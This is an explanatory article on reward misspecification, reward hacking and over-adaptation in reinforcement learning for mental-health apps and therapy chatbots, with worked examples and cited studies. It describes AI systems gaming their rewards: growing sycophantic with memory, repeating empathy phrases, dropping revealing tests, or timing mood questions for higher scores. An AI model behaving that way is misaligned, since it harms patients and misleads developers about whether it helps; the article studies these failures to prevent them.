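# Reward misspecification and over-adaptation in reinforcement learning for health and therapy

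## Reinforcement learning, reward signals and systems that adapt to a patient's state

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. Some health apps use it to choose which message to send a patient and when. AI companies use it to train the language models behind chatbots, including those people consult about their mental health. The outcomes that matter, such as less depression or a return to ordinary social life, take weeks or months to show, so developers usually reward something that arrives sooner, such as a mood rating or a thumbs-up. A system can then become very good at earning this reward while helping the patient little or even harming them.

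Reinforcement learning could choose the messages in an app for people with social anxiety disorder, a persistent fear of embarrassment in company that is out of proportion to any real threat. Every afternoon the app sends a breathing exercise, a suggestion to ring a friend or a reminder that staying in tonight is fine. Every evening it asks for a mood rating from 1 to 9. The *state* is the information the app has on record when it chooses a message, which here is the day of the week, the average rating over the past seven days and yesterday's message. The message is the *action* and the evening rating is the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as sending the breathing exercise on a Friday after a bad week. Learning means changing the policy so that the ratings go up.

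*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) describes StayWell, a 60-day texting programme. Its algorithm picked one of six kinds of tip, or no tip, and one of three time windows. It was designed to raise users' daily mood ratings, which were on a scale of 1 to 9, and it updated a separate statistical model for each person every morning. The trial found no significant difference in symptom reduction between messages chosen by the algorithm and messages chosen at random.

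In an earlier study, *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions*, Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues (2020) surveyed 114 socially anxious people six times a day for five weeks but sent them no recommendations. The researchers used the answers to work out which of ten coping strategies, ranging from tackling the problem directly to watching television and gaming, an app should recommend in which circumstances. The reward was 1 if a person rated an attempt to manage their feelings above the average for the whole group, and 0 otherwise. Someone who rates everything low will therefore rarely produce a 1, whatever the app recommends.

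### Immediate and later rewards

The message that earns the best rating tonight may not be the best one for the month. RL handles this with a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system's objective is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on.

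An invented example shows the effect of γ. Suppose the "stay in" message leads to a rating of 7 tonight and 5 on every later evening, while a message encouraging the person to go to a party for half an hour leads to 4 tonight and 6 on every later evening. With γ at 0.5, the discounted total is 12 for staying in and 10 for the party. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 52 and 58. The party message has the higher total whenever γ is above 0.75.

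A *contextual bandit* is a simpler form of RL that picks the action with the best expected immediate reward and ignores later effects, as if γ were 0. It would send "stay in" every time. Ameko and colleagues explain that a bandit assumes each choice is independent of the others, whereas full RL assumes that an action changes the states that follow. Full RL is more realistic for a socially anxious person, since an evening at home can make the next invitation harder to accept.

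Yet bandits are the most common RL algorithms in trials of digital interventions, according to Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. Limited data is probably part of the reason. Their own trial, LowSalt4Life 2, tests an app for people with high blood pressure that can send a notification when the user arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, and they expected only two to four such arrivals per person per week. With so few, it is hard to learn how a notification affects someone's habits two months later. The review *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) favours optimising long-term outcomes because addiction has delayed consequences, but lists sparse rewards, shifting behaviour and limited training data among the obstacles.

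### Prompting apps and chatbots

StayWell and LowSalt4Life 2 are among the apps that choose the content and timing of prompts. Researchers call many of these just-in-time adaptive interventions. The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes the aim as reaching people when they are at risk of a harmful behaviour, or open to a healthy one, and also willing to receive help. HeartSteps, which Ribba (2023) discusses in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, sends walking suggestions and uses the number of steps in the next 30 minutes as its reward. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google, report a large randomised trial.

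Many of these apps keep learning from the patients who use them. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* distinguishes "offline" algorithms, which use an existing data set to improve the rules for future users, from "online" ones, which refine the rules for current users. Its two examples of online learning are Oralytics, which encourages tooth-brushing, and MiWaves, which aims to reduce cannabis use among 18- to 25-year-olds. An online algorithm has to experiment on the patients using the app. A common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible values for the reward each option would earn, draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw, so it sometimes tries options about which little is known.

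Developers do most of a chatbot's reinforcement learning before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses using a weighted set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Talking to the chatbot does not normally retrain it, though a user's thumbs-up may help to train a later version.

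The chatbot still adapts to that person because the conversation so far shapes each reply, and many assistants now carry information about the user from one session to the next, as *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes. This adaptation can amplify habits the model learned in training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) used two weeks of context from 38 people and found that models tended to become more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed or gave praise when the facts did not justify it. Memory profiles produced the largest increases, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in its own product in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

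In a prompting app, the patient's own ratings and clicks can change the policy. Developers usually train a chatbot's policy on other people's approval or with a program that simulates a user, and the finished model then responds to the patient's messages.

### What the systems are rewarded for

Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that health rewards "rarely arrive as a single, timely, uncontested signal". Death is an important but rare outcome, and a reward for short hospital stays can encourage early discharge. Zhao notes that engagement apps often use a short-term behavioural proxy as the reward, and that raising it may not improve lasting health.

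A *proxy reward* of this kind can be only loosely related to health. *pH-RL* (el Hassouni, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2021) added RL to MoodBuster, a mental-health app, to increase daily use of its therapy modules. Users rated their mood from 1 to 7, and the ratings were included in the state. The reward combined the share of messages received with the number of ratings entered, so a rating of 1 added as much to the reward as a rating of 7. Another texting project, *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023), asked users to rate the helpfulness of messages from 1 to 5 and tracked whether they clicked the links.

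Some chatbot developers compute the reward without human feedback. In *RLVER* (2025), by Wang, Ma and colleagues, a language model plays a user with a persona and a hidden intention, and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The final score, divided by 100, is the chatbot's reward. *TherapyGym* (2026), by Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, also uses a simulated patient but rewards technique. A second language model grades the whole dialogue on nine skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists, and subtracts penalties for safety failures such as ignoring a crisis.

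| Reward | Example | What it measures | How soon it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | MoodBuster; LowSalt4Life 2 | Messages received and ratings entered; opening the app | Within 30 minutes (LowSalt4Life 2) or during the day (MoodBuster) | Whether the person is getting better, or no longer needs the app |
| Self-rated mood | StayWell | One answer from 1 to 9 | About three hours after the tip | Days without a reply; symptoms and daily functioning |
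| Measured behaviour | HeartSteps | Steps after a walking suggestion | 30 minutes | How much walking is right for this person |
| User approval | ChatGPT | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Soon after the reply, though training on it comes later | Whether the reply was true or good for the user |
| Simulated emotion | RLVER | A program's estimate of how an invented user feels | Each turn, with the final score at the end of the dialogue | Real people, and anything after the conversation |
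| Clinical rubric | TherapyGym | Therapist skill as a language model grades it, minus safety penalties | After a ten-turn dialogue | Whether a patient recovers |

No row contains a patient's score on a standard symptom questionnaire, and even the clinical rubric rates the therapist rather than the patient. StayWell did collect two such questionnaires, the PHQ-8 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, but only at enrolment and after the 60 days, when the later scores came too late to guide any message.

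Designers can combine signals. In *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, Keerthana and Gupta (2025) propose a reward that adds engagement to emotional fit and subtracts safety violations. Their state includes an estimate of the user's emotions, and a separate constraint limits harm (constrained RL). Someone still has to choose the weights, and Zhao argues that those weights embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. He adds that if a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the result shows a specification problem and does not yet establish which policy is best.

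### Misspecification, hacking and over-adaptation

*Reward misspecification* is a gap between what the reward measures and the outcome its designers want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap for an action *a* in a state *s* as Δ(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − R\*(s,a), the proxy reward minus the true one. Nobody can compute this gap for a patient because R\* is unknown, but the formula shows that it can vary from one state to another. In LowSalt4Life 2, for example, the reward is based on opening the app near a restaurant, which is a reasonable sign of interest in low-salt food during the first months. Once a person has learned to choose such food without the app, the same reward counts their success as a failure. Gonzalez and colleagues anticipated this problem and expected that the algorithm might send too few messages late in the study, but they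 accepted that because people tire of notifications anyway.

Misspecification on that scale is common, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) claims that proxy rewards for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified in practice. How a system behaves when its proxy reward differs from the intended goal matters more.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward without achieving the outcome that designers meant the reward to track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, first defined it formally, as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Usage varies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* applies the term wherever the proxy greatly overvalues a single action, while Riachi and colleagues reserve it for a system that exploits the channel through which it receives its reward. They give the medical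 example of a treatment system that also decides which tests to order. If bad results lower its reward, the system may stop suggesting the blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection.

A mood app's algorithm could similarly increase its reward by changing when the app asks about mood. In StayWell, the mood question came three hours after the tip, so an algorithm that chose the time of the tip also chose the time of the question. If people feel better at six than at noon, asking at six produces a higher reward without any change in their health. The design allows for this possibility, but the trial did not report it happening.

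*Over-adaptation* has no settled technical definition. Here it means fitting a person's present state or reactions so closely that the system responds to noise, reinforces a symptom or changes the person in ways that make the reward easier to obtain. The anxiety app could do all three. It might send the breathing exercise every Friday because two Fridays happened to go well. It might learn that "stay in" messages bring relief, and send them to someone whose illness largely involves avoiding going out. Over some months, it might help reduce the person's social demands so much that high ratings come easily.

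Over-adaptation overlaps with reward hacking but is not the same, since a system can adapt to noise even when its reward measures health perfectly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, uses the related term "over-personalization" for assistants that keep returning to a preference the user is tired of, bring up private facts in the wrong setting, or personalise an answer that did not call for it. These are mostly failures of tact, whereas over-adaptation in therapy also includes cases where the user is delighted with the result.

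### Who counts as vulnerable

Vulnerable people, for this purpose, are those whose symptoms can alter what they report, what they want or what they reward. Most of the signals in the table pass through at least one of those, or imitate it. (Designers of prompting apps also speak of a "state of vulnerability", but they mean a passing moment of risk, such as an urge to smoke.)

Patients' own reports are the best-documented case of a signal that illness can distort. *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life* describes a comparison by Ben-Zeev and Young, in which hospital patients with depression recalled 7 of 13 symptoms as worse than they had rated them at the time, and none as milder. People without depression recalled 4 symptoms as worse and 4 as milder. The illness may therefore distort an evening rating that sums up the day. Asking about the present moment reduces the problem, but the same review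 notes that it does not remove distorted thinking. Zhao warns that a missing answer can mean disengagement rather than a neutral day, yet *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness* found that participants answered daily surveys slightly more often when their depression was worse than usual for them.

What a patient wants can also be part of the disorder. Socially anxious people often rely on "safety behaviours" such as avoiding eye contact or rehearsing sentences. When an encounter goes well, they credit the precaution, according to *Sub-types of safety behaviours and their effects on social anxiety disorder*, so the fear persists despite the evidence against it. An app that learned to suggest precautions would give them what they want, and would probably get good ratings for it.

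A patient's condition can affect what they find rewarding, and so the feedback they give a system. Ribba describes research that models altered reward learning in anhedonia, the loss of pleasure common in depression, and a model of addiction in which the drug triggers the brain's "better than expected" signal every time, even when the user fully expects its effect. Someone with an addiction may click on, or return to, whatever serves the craving. With a chatbot, the reward may be agreement, and a user may well give a thumbs-up to a conversation that reinforces a distorted belief. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which takes its title from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce, describes a loop in which the chatbot validates the user's distorted belief and the validation strengthens it.

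## Formal analysis: what happens when the reward only stands in for health

In the anxiety app, several steps separate the reward from the person's anxiety. The person's condition, here how much fear restricts their life, affects how they feel on a given evening. That feeling affects the rating they give or what a sensor picks up, and a formula turns the rating or sensor reading into the reward. The algorithm receives only this final number, so it can't distinguish recovery from an increase caused by a change at a later step.

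### From the condition to the number

A person's feelings and condition can move in opposite directions, as when staying in brings relief but worsens the condition. Maximising how the person feels one evening at a time would therefore be a poor goal, even if those feelings were measured perfectly.

Measurements of feelings are also imperfect. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* examines 11 smartphone questions that researchers had developed with patients and then adapted for people without a diagnosis. Several studies used the adapted version before anyone validated it. It has separate questions for feelings such as anxiety, loneliness and relaxation. A single rating like StayWell's merges all of these, so an evening at home that leaves someone less anxious but lonelier might not change the rating. Asking the questions can also affect the answers. In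 *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, 58 people gave feedback after 21 days of prompts about suicidal thoughts. Thirteen said that answering had worsened their mood, and another 13 said that it had improved their mood.

Some designs estimate emotion from a face, a voice or a text instead of asking people how they feel. This puts another step between the reward and health, because people do not always show what they feel. A socially anxious person may smile through a conversation they want to leave, and a flat voice can come from depression, tiredness or a cold. If the developers train the estimator on onlookers' judgements, it can learn only how people appear to others. Random errors mainly slow RL down. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the algorithm will favour whatever triggers them. If the estimator treats exclamation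 marks as joy, messages that provoke exclamation marks will earn more reward.

Ratings can also go missing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) studies rewards that are "missing not at random", meaning the chance of recording a reward depends on the reward itself, even among people in the same state who received the same action. Its example is patients who skip self-reports when their symptoms worsen.

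An invented example shows how this can mislead an algorithm. Suppose a person answers the evening question 90% of the time when their mood is 7 and 30% of the time when it is 3. After message A, their mood is 7 on half of the evenings and 3 on the other half, so the true average is 5. The recorded average is 6, because most of the 3s are missing. After message B, their mood is 5.5 every evening, and the recorded average is also 5.5. The algorithm will choose A, even though the person's true average mood is lower after A and all of their bad evenings follow it.

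It is unclear whether people stop answering prompts when they feel worst. In *Real-life Psychological Experiences and Cardiac Autonomic Physiology*, heart attack survivors with more negative mood answered slightly fewer prompts (a correlation of −0.22), and *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention*, a review of depression studies, lists worsening symptoms among the reasons for dropping out. But people with serious mental illness answered slightly more often when their depression was worse, as the previous section noted, and in *A Change Would Do You Good…or Would It?* girls with less negative emotion were more likely to miss a later depression questionnaire. In the study of prompts about suicidal thoughts, the most common reason for missing a prompt was being busy.

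*Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* found that earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict a missed prompt in people starting psychotherapy. This is only partly reassuring, because the test relies on the previous answer and so would not detect someone who felt all right at noon, felt terrible at six and ignored the phone.

Wei and colleagues propose using the following state to estimate missing rewards. They fit a "bridge function" *b* of the state, the action and the following state, whose average value, for any given reward, equals that reward. They fit it to the cases with recorded rewards and use it to fill in the others. The method works only if the following state carries information about the missing reward. Hospitals often have such information, since laboratory results keep arriving when a patient skips a questionnaire. The anxiety app's state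 consists largely of past ratings, so when a user submits no ratings for a week, the app loses both the reward and most of the information needed to estimate it.

### Three ways to get the formula wrong

Even if the ratings arrive and are accurate, designers have to turn them into a reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort the possible mistakes into three kinds.

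*Misweighting* means that the reward contains the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. A therapy chatbot might earn points for improving a user's mood and lose 100 points for overlooking a sign of suicide risk. Suppose a chattier style with fewer direct questions causes one extra oversight in every thousand conversations. The expected penalty is 0.1 points per conversation, so the style increases the expected reward if it raises the average mood score by more than that. Zhao warns developers not to express hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can favour violating them when gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. Milder weighting problems arise with the penalty that some apps subtract for the burden of each message.

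An *ontological* misspecification uses the wrong measure for the right concept. In Pan and colleagues' traffic example, a city wants less congestion and could measure it by commute time or by average speed. For social anxiety, designers might measure recovery by counting calm evenings, when counting evenings out would be closer to what they mean. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a real case in a medical chatbot. The reward included an empathy score, and early in training the model sometimes repeated empathetic statements while giving little information. The developers noticed this because they were reading about 50 high-reward conversations a day.

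In a misspecification of *scope*, the reward measures the right thing but over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. A chatbot that is rewarded for the user's mood at the end of a session could score well by keeping an anxious person talking until two in the morning. The reward would miss the harm to the person's work the next day because mood is measured only when the session ends.

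Not every misspecified reward does harm. Of the nine that Pan and colleagues built, only five lowered the true reward. But a reward can also cause trouble without dramatic hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a poor output a middling score can slow improvement. If the score is above the model's current average, training moves the model towards the poor output and can stall there. In therapy, the poor output might be a bland "that sounds hard", which no grader would rate highly but which would still score higher than most of what an untrained model produces.

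### The glucose and pandemic simulations

Pan and colleagues tested their nine rewards in an Atari game and in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and type 1 diabetes. They trained policies on each proxy reward, mostly varying the size of the neural network, and scored the policies on a second reward they designated as the true one. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

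In the diabetes simulator, the policy reads a patient's glucose level every five minutes and sets the insulin dose. The proxy reward measured health, favoring a low risk of dangerous glucose levels. The "true" reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, which the researchers justified by imagining a patient who cannot afford the safest plan. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the health risk further but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose, so the harm was to the patient's finances rather than their health.

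The pandemic policy chose each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep social-distancing rules in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. Its reward counted infections and the severity of the rules but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. But they also imposed strict rules when the public could see little sign of disease, which the true reward penalised. The behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions and found them with four of the nine rewards. For a health app, this would mean that a reward's success with last year's model is only limited evidence that it will work with a more capable one.

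Later researchers made the diabetes task more relevant to medicine by swapping the two rewards. In *Correlated Proxies*, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The paper also defines reward hacking in a way that suits health care. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy, such as current practice. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces *less* true reward than the base policy did. Most of the rewards in the previous section's table would probably count as reasonable proxies. For example, people who rate their mood higher tend to be healthier, but that correlation may no longer hold once a system optimises the rating.

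| Policy in the simulator | Patient health, diabetes (thousands) | True reward, pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for choosing unusual *actions* | −74.8 | −12.3 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for reaching unusual *situations* | −47.6 | −11.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.7 |

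Scores closer to zero are better. In the diabetes task, optimising the proxy alone performed very poorly. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than normal at each step and still bring the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual glucose levels detects this problem, but penalising unusual doses does not. Similarly, a therapy chatbot could be only a little more reassuring than a good therapist in each reply, yet after three months leave the user in a state that no therapist would have led them to.

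The table somewhat overstates how well the penalties work, because the researchers chose the best strength for each one by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a developer could not do this in practice. Their method trains the policy against the worst reward function that is still correlated with the proxy to a given degree. It did better in the worst case in both health simulators and was competitive on the true reward. But it needs an estimate of that correlation, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

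In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead learn a correction to the proxy reward. They learn it from preferences between pairs of simulated histories, one from the policy trained on the proxy and one from a reference policy. This method beat or matched every alternative they tried, including in the diabetes and pandemic tasks. However, the preferences came from the true reward with added noise, not from clinicians. In the diabetes task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made results worse again.

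All of this evidence comes from simulators in which someone has specified the true reward. It establishes that a sensible-looking proxy can lead to severe harm and that some remedies work when the true reward is available for checking, but not how often such harm happens to patients.

### Leaving out part of what matters

A theoretical result helps to explain why the simulations went wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a world with L attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system's reward includes only J of these attributes (J < L). They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it to gain more of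 an attribute the reward includes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes, but it also applies to therapy. Suppose a patient values calm evenings, feeling understood, time with friends and practice at facing feared situations, and each has a score. The patient's wellbeing is the sum of the four scores. Because the patient's time and energy are limited, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The reward counts only calm evenings and feeling understood.

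Suppose a patient partway through a demanding course of therapy scores 1 on each of the two rewarded attributes, calm and feeling understood, and 7 on each of the other two. Their wellbeing is 16. The system shifts effort towards the rewarded attributes until all four scores are 5, and wellbeing rises to 20. A trial that stopped there would have looked successful. But the system continues until the rewarded scores are about 7.1 and the other two are 0, which brings wellbeing down to 14.1, lower than at the start. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

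The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete reward will eventually take the person below any given level of wellbeing, whichever algorithm is used.

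The theorem's assumptions may not hold for a mood app. It concerns a system that optimises its reward completely, and StayWell's algorithm, with its few kinds of tip, is nowhere near that. It also assumes that improving one thing a person values eventually means giving up some of another. But a walk can improve mood, sleep and fitness together, and people who are very unwell may have a lot of room to improve on everything at once. The theory is more worrying for a capable chatbot that someone talks to for hours a day, because those hours are taken from other activities. It also treats the person's values as fixed, so it does not cover rewards that change the person.

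Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to prevent the system from affecting anything its reward omits, so that gains in a suitably built reward are real gains. The second is to keep revising the reward, before the system has moved far, so that it always covers what the person currently cares about most. A clinician who reviewed the patient above at 5, 5, 5 and 5 could add time with friends to the reward or switch the system off. Both remedies depend on somebody monitoring the attributes that the reward leaves out.

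### Reassurance tonight or exposure for later

Even if every rating is accurate, a reward that covers the wrong period can do as much damage as one that measures the wrong thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anxiety app can send either of two messages. Reassurance improves tonight's mood by 1 point and has no effect afterwards. An exposure exercise, in which the person deliberately does something they fear, lowers tonight's mood by 1 point but raises mood by 0.3 points on every later day.

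With discount factor γ, reassurance is worth 1. The exposure exercise is worth

−1 + 0.3(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = −1 + 0.3γ/(1 − γ).

The app recommends exposure if this is greater than 1, so 0.3γ/(1 − γ) must exceed 2. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 0.3γ > 2 − 2γ, or 2.3γ > 2. The discount factor must therefore be above 2/2.3, or about 0.87. At γ = 0.8, exposure is worth only 0.2, so the app reassures. At γ = 0.9, exposure is worth 1.7, so the app recommends it.

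A contextual bandit compares only tonight's values, 1 and −1, so it reassures every night. More data will not change this, because the bandit's estimate of tonight's mood is already correct. *Correlated Proxies* describes the usual training of chatbots on human preferences as essentially a bandit problem, since each reply receives its own reward. Training on whole conversations, as RLVER does, extends the horizon only to the end of the chat, but the benefit of exposure does not begin until the next day.

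The threshold of 0.87 applies to daily steps. An app that makes a decision every hour with a γ of 0.99 has a daily discount factor of 0.99^24, or about 0.79, so it would still reassure. The threshold also depends on whether the benefit fades. If the benefit shrinks by 10% a day, the daily γ has to exceed 0.95, and if it shrinks by 15% a day, reassurance is the better choice under the app's reward at any γ below 1. Choosing γ therefore depends on how long the benefit of an exercise lasts, a clinical fact that designers may not know.

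### When the outcome is survival

Because mood ratings cause so much trouble, designers might prefer to reward an outcome that nobody disputes. Researchers have tried this in intensive care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Riachi and colleagues describe a system that learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from hospital records. It received +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. A γ of 0.99 made a late death count almost as much as an early one.

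Such a reward leaves much less room for misspecification, although it ignores things like length of stay. However, it arrives only once per patient, after a long series of doses. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that without intermediate feedback, it is hard to tell which decisions contributed to the outcome. Using StayWell's final symptom questionnaires as the reward would create the same problem.

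Many designers therefore add intermediate rewards. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on a standard score of organ failure, and *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) calls frequent rewards tied to the mechanism of disease the main defence against systems that exploit quirks in the records. But intermediate rewards bring back the proxy problem. *medR* (2026) found that policies trained with bonuses for stability earned them by keeping patients safe without making them better. A therapy app rewarded for steady mood could likewise keep a patient's mood steady without improving it.

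Designers can partly fix this problem by rewarding *changes* in a health score Φ, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the original reward. Riachi and colleagues explain that this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is. With γ at 0.99, holding a patient at a score of 10 adds 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 per step, so the agent no longer gains from keeping the score where it is. If the original reward was wrong, the best policy will still be wrong, because the added term doesn't change it.

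Learning from records causes additional problems. One sepsis policy that used organ-failure scores recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively, but the patients often do badly anyway, so heavy treatment is correlated with low reward in the data. The records contained almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so the system could not learn how such patients would fare without treatment.

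The same gaps distort attempts to check a policy before using it. Riachi and colleagues discuss a system for ordering blood tests whose developers compared it with doctors and with policies that ordered at random. One random policy ordered a test only 1% of the time, less often than the doctors did, yet it scored as more informative than the doctors' ordering under the standard method of estimating results from the records.

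## Formal analysis: adapting to a person whose mood and preferences change

The calculations so far treat the effects of a system's messages as known and the person's values as fixed. A real app starts with only a few ratings from someone whose mood goes up and down, and its messages may change what that person wants. It can over-adapt by fitting noise in the ratings, by accommodating a symptom or by changing the person to suit the reward. These problems need different remedies. For example, more data stops an app from fitting noise but also helps it find the messages that best accommodate a symptom.

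### Fitting noise

Suppose the anxiety app has seven messages that are equally good for one person. It sends each one on three evenings, which takes three weeks. The person's ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the messages, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the average of three ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5/√3, or about 0.87.

The app then favours the message with the highest average. Among seven random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest is 1.35 on average. (This is 7∫xφ(x)Φ(x)⁶dx, because any of the seven draws can be the largest, with density φ(x), and the other six fall below x with probability Φ(x)⁶.) The chosen message will therefore seem about 1.35 × 0.87 ≈ 1.2 points better than it is. The lowest average is too low by the same amount, so the best and worst messages seem 2.3 points apart on a nine-point scale.

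Statisticians call the overestimate the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes it from regret, which is the loss from not choosing the best option. With seven equally good messages, the overestimate is 1.2 points and the regret is zero, so the patient loses nothing, although the developers may wrongly conclude that personalisation works. The patient starts to lose when some messages are better than others. If one of two messages is truly half a point better, the app will still prefer the worse one 34% of the time, because the difference between their three-rating averages has a standard deviation of about 1.22.

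The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings. Reducing it from 1.2 points to 0.2 would take about 100 ratings per message, or nearly two years at one rating per evening. If the app also learned which message suits each day of the week, it would need to estimate 49 averages, and collecting three ratings for each would take 147 evenings.

An online algorithm corrects some of these mistakes. If it keeps sending a message that got high ratings by chance at first, new ratings will pull the average down. But if a message gets low ratings by chance at first, the app may stop sending it and so collect no new ratings to correct the average. The app could permanently drop an exposure exercise that happened to coincide with three bad days at work. Thompson sampling reduces this risk because it sometimes retries such messages.

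HeartSteps ran a separate algorithm for each user, and *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) checked how much of its apparent learning was chance. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the algorithm made the same prediction on at least 90% of days, either that a walking suggestion would help or that it would not. The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times with users for whom suggestions made no difference, and about a fifth of the simulated trials produced at least as many users with such consistent predictions. When they examined the 18 users individually, they concluded that chance was an unlikely explanation for 13 and a possible one for the other five. The algorithm probably did learn something real, since it predicted that suggestions would help 17 of the 18, more than in any simulated trial. StayWell also modelled each person separately, but over 60 days,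 whereas HeartSteps had 90 days with up to five decisions a day.

### Learning from other people's ratings

Pooling ratings across people reduces the illusory advantage, assuming everyone responds to the messages in the same way. If 100 people each rate every message three times, each average uses 300 ratings, and the illusory advantage falls from 1.2 points to about 0.12.

Oralytics, the tooth-brushing app, pooled data from all its participants because each had only 140 occasions for a prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reports a simulation, built from the trial's data, in which full pooling achieved an average brushing score only slightly higher than separate models did (69.7 versus 69.4). Pooling did not prevent every false conclusion. The algorithm seemed to have learned that morning prompts worked for people who had been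 brushing badly, had received several prompts that week and had not opened the app the day before, but the same pattern appeared in simulations where prompts had no effect on such people.

The harm from pooling data across people depends on how much they differ. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, simulated a walking app with two hidden groups of users. An activity suggestion was the right choice in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other. A fully pooled algorithm treated the groups almost identically, sending suggestions 49% and 46% of the time. Separate models sent them 65% and 49% of the time, and the researchers' method sent them 59% and 36% of the time. Their method models each person as the population average plus a personal deviation. It estimates from the data how large these deviations tend to be, so it relies more on the group when people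 respond alike.

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on tuning prompts for language models, describes a compromise of this kind, which corrects the winner's curse by pulling each noisy estimate towards the overall mean. The estimate keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of its apparent advantage, where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between options and s is the standard error of the estimate. For the seven messages, s² is 2.25/3 = 0.75. If τ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or one quarter, and the apparent advantage of 1.2 points shrinks to 0.3. We can hardly estimate τ from one person's 21 ratings, but we can estimate it from other people's ratings.

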